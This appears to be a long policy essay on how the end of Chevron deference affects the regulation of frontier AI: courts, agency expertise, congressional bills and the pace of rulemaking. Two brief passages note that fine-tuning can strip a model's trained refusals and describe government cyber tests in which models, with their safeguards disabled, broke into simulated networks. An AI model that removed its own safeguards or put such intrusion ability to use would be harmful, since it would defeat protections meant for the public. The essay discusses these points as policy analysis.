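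The phrase "most deferential" comes from a 1983 decision in which the Court gave agencies extra latitude for predictions "at the frontiers of science". An AI regulator would make many such predictions, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Even *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025), from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed Chevron deference, accepts that deference to scientific and technical judgments may "for better or worse, remain alive and well". It finds the *Seven County* ruling consistent with *Loper Bright*, reasoning that the best reading of the environmental statute gives agencies wide discretion.

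Other parts of the ruling may not carry over to AI. Kavanaugh repeatedly relied on the environmental statute being "purely procedural". The agency has to write a report, but it may then approve the project whatever the report contains. He contrasted this with laws such as the Clean Air Act, which limit what an agency may decide. A statute on frontier models would probably impose duties on developers, as the Clean Air Act does on polluters. Kavanaugh also noted that a company whose project an agency rejects can still argue that the governing statute did not allow the agency to consider environmental harm. A developer refused permission to release a model could similarly argue that the statute did not allow the agency to consider the risk it relied on, and the court would decide that question independently.

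*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 comment in the Harvard Law Review, warns that the justices can defer when they want to narrow a statute and interpret independently when they distrust an agency. Before 2024, courts deferred on law, fact and policy alike, so it mattered less how they classified a dispute. One study of environmental and labour cases found that courts upheld agencies about 64 percent of the time under both *Chevron* and arbitrariness review. Now the classification can decide the case, yet Kavanaugh spent only a few sentences on it. He could have treated the whole dispute as one about the meaning of "detailed" and given the agency no deference.

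The objection is persuasive about the ruling's brief reasoning. It is less clear that the justices are deciding cases by the result they want, since the three who wrote separately also sided with the agency. Their narrower ground was that the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of the oil it would carry. Still, the agency in this case had approved a project, and an AI regulator that blocks a release can't be sure of the same treatment.

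The Harvard comment proposes that courts classify statutory words as legal or discretionary and apply the same classification to every statute. For instance, courts might interpret "detailed" independently but leave the agency discretion over what is "feasible." Drafters of an AI statute could then choose words knowing how courts would treat them.

It also mentions Stephenson's proposed test for implied delegation, which would revive an approach from *Gray v. Powell* (1941). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court deferred to an agency's conclusion that a railway with arrangements at several coal mines was not a coal "producer". Under this approach, courts defer to an agency when it applies a statutory term to particular facts, but not when the dispute is about the text in the abstract. That would help an agency that had examined a fine-tuned copy of a model and concluded that the copy was a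 new model. But in *Loper Bright*, the Court described *Gray* as confined to "factbound determinations" and said that courts of that period had not followed it consistently.

### What judges get wrong

The best-known example of judicial confusion about science is *Ohio v. EPA*, decided the day before *Loper Bright*, in which the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend a federal rule on smog. In the majority opinion, Justice Gorsuch repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, when he meant nitrogen oxides, the compounds that help form smog. Reilly and King (2024) reported in *Post-Chevron era tests courts’ readiness to tackle science* that the Court soon issued a corrected version. The New Republic's *Why the Supreme Court Shouldn’t Try to Do the EPA’s Job* points out that opinions circulate several times among the justices before publication, and that nobody seems to have caught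 the mistake.

The error did not affect the result. The majority suspended the rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to explain whether it still made sense after some of the states it covered dropped out. Courts also applied this test, called arbitrary-and-capricious review, under *Chevron*, so keeping *Chevron* deference would not have changed the outcome. For AI, the majority's reasoning is more worrying than the chemistry error, because an agency may understand the technology better than any judge and still lose for leaving an objection unanswered.

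Reilly and King give other examples. At a 2006 hearing on greenhouse gases, a lawyer corrected Justice Scalia for confusing the stratosphere with the troposphere. "Troposphere, whatever," Scalia replied. "I told you before I'm not a scientist." In January 2024 James Cain, a trial judge in Louisiana, said that pollution "doesn't really discriminate based on race", apparently unaware of research showing that people of colour are more exposed to it. Soon afterwards he barred the agency from considering racial disparities in Louisiana's pollution permits. His remark bore more directly on the dispute than Scalia's, but it does not show that knowing the research would have changed his ruling.

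These anecdotes don't show how often judges make mistakes or how often a mistake changes a ruling. Renée Landers, a law professor, told Reilly and King that courts may not be "the right place" for complex scientific decisions. John Vecchione, the lawyer for the Rhode Island fishing companies, was "highly skeptical" that judges with arts degrees would start telling agencies how DNA works. He expected most disputes to involve agencies doing things Congress had not authorized. The ruling on laboratory tests fits his prediction, since the judge rejected the FDA's claim of authority without rejecting its science.

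A technical misunderstanding could still determine how a judge answers the legal question in an AI case. Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests, but a judge who thought it could only narrow what a model does might interpret "new model" to exclude fine-tuned copies. Once that interpretation became precedent, better evidence about fine-tuning would not by itself change it.

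### How courts get technical help

Judges can get help with technical subjects. In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that the parties are "steeped in the subject matter", as are the outsiders who file written arguments, called amicus briefs. In environmental cases, courts have also appointed their own experts, asked both sides for a joint technical appendix, and ordered further explanation after a hearing.

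In an ordinary lawsuit over harm from an AI product, each side can call expert witnesses and cross-examine the other's. A court reviewing a federal rule normally relies on the record that the agency compiled rather than on expert testimony at a trial. Researchers who want to influence the facts the court considers therefore need to submit their evidence during the public comment period. They can still explain the technology in an amicus brief when the dispute is about the meaning of a word such as "model".

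Briefs from opposing sides help judges most when both sides are well informed. The developer of a frontier model usually knows far more about it than the agency or outside researchers do, and has a reason to present evidence selectively. Independent experts can explain how fine-tuning works in general, but they may be unable to check a company's claims about an unreleased system.

Courts have managed reasonably well with technical health statutes so far. The Yale essay found that *Loper Bright* had only modest effects in most health cases during its first year. In a dispute over generic drugs, a trial court in Washington studied the FDA's long-standing approach in detail and used it as a guide to the statute. In another dispute, about when two products are the "same drug", the city's federal appeals court treated the agency's view as persuasive "at most". Those judges could draw on decades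 of agency practice, but there is much less of it for frontier AI.

### Whether the government has the expertise

Deference on technical questions makes sense only if the agency knows more than the court. The federal government's main AI testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, before taking its current name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI systems, concentrating on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

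The centre is small for this task. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

Its leadership has also been unstable. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director, and that NIST's own director took over temporarily. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre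 in November as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

The centre still publishes some technical work, but the public has little recent evidence of how it tests the leading American models. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. However, NIST lists later work, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The models named in the centre's 2026 assessments are all Chinese.

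An agency's limited expertise weakens the case for deferring to it, but does not make judges the better choice. A small team that has tested many models will still know more about them than a court that sees one case. The better response is for courts to scrutinize the agency's record more closely. If a regulator relied on a developer's own test results without checking them, a judge could find its reasoning inadequate without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

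Courts may also reject a rule that rests on unpublished tests, because agencies generally have to disclose the technical studies behind a proposed rule so that people can comment on them. CAISSI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so if Congress gave another agency the power to regulate frontier models, that agency might have to rely on the centre's findings. Its rules would be easier to defend if the centre's methods were published. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone with a task. A regulator could later cite the finished guidance to support its choice of a biological-weapons test.

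## Congress and the pace of AI legislation

Judges, agencies and the government's small testing centre all have limits, but Congress could settle many disputed questions about AI by statute. Supporters of reduced deference predict that it will, and it has had more than two years since *Loper Bright* to do so.

Congress passes few laws of any kind. In *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report*, Senator Eric Schmitt (2025), a Missouri Republican, counts 27 bills that Congress sent to the president in 2023. He cites this figure, along with the 101 agencies that have each published more than fifty final rules since 2000, to argue that agencies have taken over lawmaking. The low count also shows how hard it is to pass a bill, although 2023 was an unusually slow year.

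In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills. Many do not advance. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), bills on AI fakes in election campaigns and on Medicare payments for algorithm-based care had not moved past introduction by August.

### Staff and technical advice

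Congress reduced its in-house expertise in 1995. A new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written about 750 studies for legislators since the 1970s, and the House cut its committee staff by about a third. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since taken over part of the closed office's work, and in 2019 it set up a team for science and technology assessment. That team is part of a large audit office, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment worked only on technology and answered to a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

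The loss matters more after *Loper Bright*, because an agency's powers now depend more on a statute's exact wording. Legislators need staff who can foresee how a word such as "model" will apply to systems that do not yet exist. Schmitt chaired a group of twenty Republican senators that discussed reforming the office that drafts bills and creating a Congressional Regulation Office. He calls these proposals good, but only in a footnote.

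A shortage of expertise only partly explains the pace of AI legislation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, wrote the two main AI bills of 2026 with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft ran to 269 pages, and they reworked its frontier provisions in seven weeks, but getting a vote has been harder.

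### Laws that passed quickly

Congress can act fast when its members agree about a harm. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it in February 2025 without opposition, the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. An earlier version had passed the Senate in December 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended.

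In 2024 Congress took only seven weeks to pass a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement in 2025.

Both statutes left agencies little to interpret on the main point, because Congress set the 48-hour limit itself in one and named TikTok in the other. A law on frontier AI is harder to write this way, because legislators would have to describe dangers that have not yet appeared. Even a bill on fake images may stall after passing one chamber. On 13 January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or spread such images, but in August Steptoe still listed it as having passed only the Senate.

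### The two main bills of 2026

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI framework that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In early June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

On 4 June, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that they argued AI policy would be "built to last" only if both parties wrote it. The draft also covered jobs, education and research, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the frontier provisions mattered most for many developers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would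 have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent, government-licensed organization to audit them every six months. Violations could cost $1 million a day. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the government's testing centre and barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it justified preempting state laws for three years.

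After seven weeks of comments, the same six members introduced a narrower bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is 74 pages long and restricts state laws less than their earlier proposal. It would require yearly audits of large frontier developers. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing outside assessment. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

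The changes won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objects that the sponsors dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. An employee could still report an incident confidentially but might lose their job for it.

The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that month that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. In a statement on Capitol Releases, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors urged Congress to act "before the next major incident".

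The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, which may help if they reintroduce it. It would still normally need sixty votes in the Senate, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

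### What an agency could define or update

An agency is safest in court when the statute expressly gives it a particular choice. The two bills do this for some terms but not others, which suggests that Congress has only partly adapted to *Loper Bright*.

| Question | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agency change the computing threshold of 10^26 operations? | No, it can only recommend changes to Congress | It can raise the threshold but not lower it |
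| Who sets criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model? | The Secretary of Commerce may | A new Under Secretary must, within 180 days |
| Who sets standards for developers' safety plans? | The Secretary of Commerce may | The Under Secretary must, with a yearly review |
| How long does the power to make these rules last? | Three years | No expiry date |

The provision on modified models is the clearest sign of adaptation. Developers would have to publish a new report when they deploy a model with a "substantial modification". The FRONTIER Act defines the term loosely, as a significant change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment, and orders the Under Secretary to set criteria for it. Because the Act delegates this discretion, a court would probably review the criteria leniently.

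The bill also resolves questions that courts might otherwise have to settle. It counts the operations used in both the original training and any later changes, so the fine-tuned copy in the earlier example, with a total of 1.21 × 10^26 operations, is a frontier model. It uses "deploy" instead of the ambiguous "release", and defines it as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. That appears to cover both models used through a website and models with downloadable weights.

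It is less clear whether the company that made the copy is a "frontier developer". The bill defines the term as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. This company produced one but did less than one percent of the training, and a court could decide either way. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The bill does not expressly let the Under Secretary settle the question, so the agency would have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one.

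The computing threshold has a more serious gap, because the Under Secretary can raise it but not lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms and hardware into account. Suppose better methods let a developer use 6 × 10^25 operations to match a dangerous model that once needed 1.2 × 10^26. The new model would fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it. The restriction protects small developers from a regulator that keeps expanding its coverage, but it also prevents the change that more efficient training is most likely to require.

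The June draft allowed even less adjustment. Its transparency duties, and the power to make rules about them, would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law on a fast-moving subject, but if they cannot agree, the law lapses even if most of them think some version of it should continue.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use the Defense Production Act for that purpose. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or "otherwise not in accordance with law". That standard would give the Secretary latitude on the facts, but judges would probably still decide what the statute means.

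### Senator Schmitt's survey and drafting guide

Schmitt, speaking for himself and not for his group of senators, recommends a very different response to *Loper Bright*. In July 2024 the group asked 101 agencies whether they had reviewed their rules, enforcement actions and pending cases in light of the decision. Twenty did not reply, and 27 did little more than point to the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. No agency mentioned any guidance from the White House. Schmitt concludes that agencies were unprepared for the decision and hostile to it.

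The replies are weak evidence of how well agencies have adapted, because the letters went out thirteen days after the decision and an agency that expects lawsuits has little reason to tell hostile senators which of its rules are vulnerable. One useful reply came from the Federal Trade Commission, which said it had "not relied on Chevron deference" to interpret any of its statutes. Bullock had expected the end of deference to make the Commission's old statute harder to apply to AI. If the reply is accurate, the Commission was not using deference to defend its interpretations, though it might have wanted to in future.

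In a guide for people who draft bills, Schmitt recommends leaving agencies as little discretion as possible. He advises against "reasonable", "appropriate", "necessary", "arbitrary and capricious" and "as defined by the Secretary", and suggests searching drafts for such words. He offers as a model the part of the Clean Air Act that limits leaks from coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. Congress set those limits itself, including a maximum of 8 percent of oven doors leaking.

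The FRONTIER Act contains all of these expressions in some form, although half of its sponsors are Republicans. They followed something closer to Bullock's advice to delegate expressly. Congress therefore has at least two competing ideas of how to write statutes after *Chevron*, and a drafter who follows Schmitt would remove much of the language that would protect an AI agency in court.

His approach has the advantage of making elected legislators take responsibility for the details. It suits coke ovens, which change slowly. The closest equivalent in AI is the threshold of 10^26 operations, and a number like that may stop matching the danger within a few years. Precise statutes would then work only if Congress kept amending them, and its record so far gives little reason to expect that.

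### Whether stalemate is a decision

If Congress passes no law on frontier AI, defenders of reduced deference can argue that the system is working as intended. A statute needs the agreement of both chambers and usually the president, and without that agreement the country has not chosen to regulate. The reaction to the June draft gives this view some support, since groups with very different interests opposed it. An agency that imposed similar rules by stretching an old statute would bypass that opposition. Delay can also improve a bill, and the seven weeks of comments seem to have improved this one.

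Critics can answer that a bill that never got a floor vote has not been rejected. The majority's leaders largely control what reaches the House floor, so the eleven bills that stalled after committee are weak evidence of what most members wanted. Even Schmitt, who wants agencies to have much less power, complains that Congress "has sat on its hands" since the decision. He also thinks legislators have used agencies to avoid "hard votes", which suggests that some of their inaction is also meant to avoid them.

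When Congress does not pass AI legislation, older statutes still apply to AI, and courts decide how. Suppose a court of appeals holds in 2027 that the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, does not let the Department of Commerce require reports on frontier AI training. A later administration could not replace the court's reading with its own, so if Congress remained deadlocked, an interpretation that no legislator voted for would be much harder to revise.

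Presidents also act when Congress does not. The executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary reviews, which developers may find hard to challenge in court. Dean Ball worried in 2024 about this kind of informal influence. If Congress does nothing, officials may rely more on private requests to developers, which would get less public debate than a formal rule.

The defence of legislative stalemate is more convincing for large new powers, such as licensing every frontier model, which already needed clear authorization from Congress before 2024. It is less convincing for smaller questions, such as whether a company that fine-tunes a model counts as its developer. Most legislators have probably never considered that question, so their silence doesn't reflect a decision to leave such companies unregulated.

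## How fast agencies respond to new technology

If Congress leaves questions about AI open, agencies have to deal with them under existing statutes. The measured times suggest that most agencies were slow to respond to new technology even when courts deferred to them. Critics of *Loper Bright* fear that agencies will now be slower, because their lawyers will advise caution and lawsuits will delay their rules, but that fear assumes agencies were reasonably fast before the decision.

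### How long a rule takes

In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) measured how long four agencies took to issue sixteen significant rules. The agencies finished these rules between January 2006 and May 2008, when Chevron deference was well established. The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to publication, ranging from eight months to nearly fourteen years. The Securities and Exchange Commission averaged a little over one year, the Department of Transportation three, the EPA five and a half, and the FDA seven. GAO chose the rules at random but warned that such a small sample does not represent all agencies.

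The advocacy group Public Citizen later found a shorter average of about two and a half years for rules with large economic effects, and almost four years at the EPA, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Public Citizen counted from when a rule first appeared on the government's published agenda, so its figures leave out any earlier work.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took 21 months to propose a rule on the safety of sightseeing flights. Before proposing a rule, an agency's lawyers, economists and technical staff draft the text, estimate its costs and its effects on small businesses, and get approval from senior officials. A White House office then reviews significant rules, generally for up to ninety days. The FAA took another 40 months to go through the public's comments, revise the rule, repeat the analyses and reviews, and publish the final version.

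| Rule | Start to proposal | Proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund data reporting (SEC) | 8 months | 5 months | 13 months |
| Human space flight (FAA) | 11 months | 12 months | 23 months |
| Ethylene oxide emissions (EPA) | 44 months | 6 months | 50 months |
| Air tour safety (FAA) | 21 months | 40 months | 61 months |
| Dietary supplements (FDA) | 73 months | 51 months | 124 months |

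For most of the sixteen rules, the agency spent at least as long preparing the proposal as on everything after it. Officials told GAO that rules on complex or new issues usually take longer, while rules with a legal deadline or strong backing from management can move faster. The space flight rule is the most encouraging example for AI, because the FAA wrote it for a new industry in less than two years.

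Chevron deference did little to shorten any of these stages. It may have saved government lawyers some work on the draft, but it mattered mainly after publication, when it made a rule more likely to survive a lawsuit.

### Whether court review slows agencies down

Many scholars think rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, Congress and presidents have added so many demands that agencies struggle to issue the rules they should. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, put much of the blame on arbitrary-and-capricious review. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but judges expect that statement to answer every important objection, so agencies keep making it longer. Since the 1970s the average rule has grown from about two pages of the Federal Register to ten. Opponents have also learned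 to file long, detailed comments, because any point the agency fails to answer may win them a lawsuit.

In 2021 the SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose more about their share buybacks. It received 183 distinct comments and issued a 209-page final rule in 2023, with 30 pages for the rule itself and 179 to explain and defend it. The Fifth Circuit still rejected the rule, finding that the SEC had not responded to the challengers' comments or properly weighed costs against benefits. Moffa's earlier research found that rules with longer explanations were no more likely to survive in court. In 2008 Justice Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, complained of a "judicially created obstacle course" that could keep agencies from responding quickly to emerging issues.

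If this kind of review, which *Loper Bright* left alone, is the main cause of delay, restoring deference would not make agencies much faster.

Other researchers doubt that ossification is common. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that they issued many rules, fairly quickly. Procedural requirements seemed to speed rules up, though this effect weakened or reversed for long-pending proposals. Their later study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), examined the volume and speed of rules from 1950 to 1990 and again found only weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem. An older study of 150 EPA rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took.

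Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the number of years a rulemaking takes means little without a standard for how long is too long. He suggested using the deadlines Congress writes into statutes, which agencies rarely meet. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) supports this for one agency, finding that the FAA had met such deadlines in half of its cases or fewer.

The two sides are partly describing different kinds of rules. Data covering all agencies include many routine rules, which can be quick even if controversial ones are slow. A binding rule on frontier AI would be new, technical and contested, so the slower cases are a better guide to how long it would take. Neither side's data can show how many rules agencies never started because the process looked too hard.

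Agencies also update rules after they issue them. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues found that three agencies had revised 183 original rules 462 times, or about two and a half times each, often without Congress or the White House requiring it. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the agencies were the EPA, the Federal Communications Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and the revisions go back to the 1970s. This is good evidence that agencies can keep revising rules, but two or three revisions over several decades would be far too few for a computing threshold that may be out of date within a year or two.

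### A drone rule and a crash-reporting order

The FAA's rule on identifying drones shows how slow an agency can be even when Congress has told it to act. In July 2016 Congress directed the FAA to develop standards for identifying drones remotely, so that people on the ground could find out who was flying them. The FAA proposed a rule on 31 December 2019 and published the final version on 15 January 2021. Drone pilots had until September 2023 to comply, and the FAA then held off enforcement until March 2024, more than seven and a half years after the statute. The lawsuit against the rule, which the FAA won in July 2022, was mainly about privacy and procedure, so Chevron deference would have made little difference.

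The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration acted much faster on automated vehicles. On 29 June 2021 it ordered 108 named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use shortly before impact. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning of them. The agency issued the order without first proposing it or inviting comment, and by 2025 had amended it three times.

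Courts still applied *Chevron* when both agencies acted, so deference does not explain the difference. The highway agency used its power under the vehicle safety statute to demand information from manufacturers while looking for safety defects. The FAA needed a rule because it was imposing new equipment requirements on an entire industry and its customers. The crash-reporting order also achieved less, because it required companies to report accidents but not to make their cars safer.

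An order of this kind would suit frontier AI fairly well, since only a few companies train the leading models and officials know little about what happens inside them. The Federal Trade Commission has a general power to demand reports from companies, and in September 2025 it used this power to ask seven of them how they test AI companion chatbots. An agency without such a power would have to get it from Congress or find it in an older statute, as the Department of Commerce did for its lapsed reporting rule on large models.

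### Faster legal tools and their risks

An information order is probably the safest of the fast tools when the statute clearly allows it. A company can still argue that the agency asked for more than the statute permits, but Craig found that courts have treated orders much more favorably than new rules since *Loper Bright*.

Guidance is quicker still, because an agency can publish its reading of a statute without asking for comments. Companies that want to avoid trouble may follow it, but guidance does not bind anyone. If an agency treats it as binding, a court can set it aside because the agency skipped the comment period. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *New Article on Loper Bright, Interpretive Rules, and Sub-regulatory Guidance* (2025) describes an article by the law professor Gwendolyn Savitz on whether agencies will now rely on guidance more often. Agencies have some reason to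 do so, because notice and comment no longer gets their readings *Chevron* deference, so they lose less by skipping it.

An agency that needs a binding rule quickly can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. It must show "good cause", for instance that waiting would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. If a test revealed that models already on sale could help an amateur make a pathogen, a regulator with power over those models could plausibly claim good cause. A court would still ask why the regulator could not wait even thirty days for comments. GAO's overview page, also called *Federal Rulemaking*, notes that agencies often invite comments on expedited rules but do not always respond to them, which gives challengers another argument.

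For uncontroversial changes, an agency can publish the proposal and the final rule on the same day. The FDA did this for one of the sixteen rules GAO reviewed, on ozone-depleting substances, and finished in eleven months. Few rules on frontier AI would be uncontroversial enough for this process.

The current administration wants to use the good-cause exception to repeal rules. In October 2025, the White House office that reviews rules gave agencies examples of when they could skip the comment period for repeals. James Valvo of Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports *Loper Bright*, called the exception "an alluring shortcut" in the newsletter Recasting Regulations and warned agencies to use it only in very rare cases. If a court rejected a rushed repeal for lack of good cause, its ruling would also make it harder for a later administration to rush out an AI safety rule.

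### Rulemaking times beside AI's pace

Even the faster rules look slow next to recent progress in AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether leading models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these tests, on a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every run they completed. The two results came eight months apart, and only one of GAO's sixteen rules, a minor one on shareholder forums, took as little time.

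Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building the harder network and that the models beat it the first time it was used. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. GPT-6 Astra needed about 43 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The results show how quickly a test can stop distinguishing between models, but not what an ordinary user could do, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A regulator that had written this network into a rule as the measure of dangerous hacking ability would have needed a new measure before the comment period opened.

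The institute also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the length would double almost three times during a thirteen-month rulemaking like the SEC's on mutual funds, and about ten times during a four-year one. The trend may not last four years, but even at the older rate the length would double six times in that period.

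These figures weaken the claim that deference let agencies keep up with technology. If *Loper Bright* adds six months of legal work to a four-year rule, it delays a rule that would have been late anyway. The delay matters more when an agency is only adjusting an existing rule, because a few months could be most of the time the change takes. Faster progress also strengthens the case for requiring developers to run whatever tests are current, rather than naming a particular test or score in the rule. An agency can write a rule that flexible only if its statute gives it enough discretion.

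### Whether agencies have become more cautious

Several writers predicted in 2024 that agencies would propose fewer and weaker rules. Some evidence now comes from interviews with nineteen current and former career officials, nearly all lawyers, who had drafted the explanations for rules. A researcher interviewed them in a project for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Notice & Comment's *Loper Bright’s Impact* reports that most had stopped relying on *Chevron* years before the Court overruled it. They already defended their reading of the statute as the best one and mentioned deference only as a fallback.

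Some drafters said they are now less likely to offer policy staff several possible readings of a statute and more likely to say that it won't support what the staff want. This is roughly the caution critics predicted, and it gives lawyers more influence over policy. Most drafters still said the decision had not transformed their work, partly because an agency can often make a reasonable case that any of several readings is the best. Some were not worried at all, because Congress had clearly delegated the decisions they deal with.

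Nineteen interviews cannot establish how agencies behave in general, and people who draft explanations may never hear about ideas that officials abandoned early. But the answers suggest that any slowdown will be uneven. An agency that wants to apply an old, general statute to AI has more reason to hesitate than one with a specific grant of power.

Agencies have also put more effort into protecting their rules. Richard Revesz ran the White House office that reviews rules during the last two years of the Biden administration. In *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (2025), he describes how agencies added clauses to keep the rest of a rule in force if a court struck down one part, and cited more of their own past rules as precedents. They also hurried to publish important rules by the spring of 2024, so that the next Congress could not easily overturn them. That push came before *Loper Bright*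 and shows that agencies can speed up when a deadline matters to them. The law firm Porter Wright (2025) sees agencies justifying their authority more carefully since the decision, as in an August 2025 proposal on drones. Extra explanation takes staff time, but none of this shows that agencies have dropped rules they would otherwise have issued.

A count of new rules would not show how the end of *Chevron* affected rulemaking, because the present administration has chosen to regulate less. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for removal for every new one, as Schmitt notes approvingly. That order would have cut the number of new rules even if *Chevron* had survived. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Ryan Mulvey on Loper’s Impact on Rulemaking*, the administration claimed to have completed 646 deregulatory actions in 2025.

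The *Loper Bright* decision and Trump's deregulation policy are also linked. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to check their rules against ten Supreme Court decisions, starting with *Loper Bright*, and to repeal any rules that were unlawful. But E&E News' *Chevron's demise could snarl Trump environmental agenda* found that agencies usually cite *Loper Bright* as only one of several reasons for an environmental rollback. It describes one exception, a proposal to narrow what counts as "harm" to protected wildlife, which relied on *Loper Bright* alone.

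A better test would compare agencies under the same president. If *Loper Bright* itself makes agencies cautious, agencies with only general powers should have cut back more on proposing new rules than agencies with specific grants of authority. If both groups have cut back equally, the president's policy is the more likely cause.

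## Net neutrality, agency reversals and certainty for developers

A new president often wants agencies to read old statutes differently, and under *Chevron* the courts often let them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Loper Bright* that this left people trying to plan in "an eternal fog of uncertainty". Justice Gorsuch's examples included net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block, slow down or favour particular websites. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) changed its reading of the statute in 2015, 2018 and 2024, before a federal appeals court chose one reading in January 2025. The case shows what AI developers might gain or lose from such a ruling.

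### Two definitions from 1996

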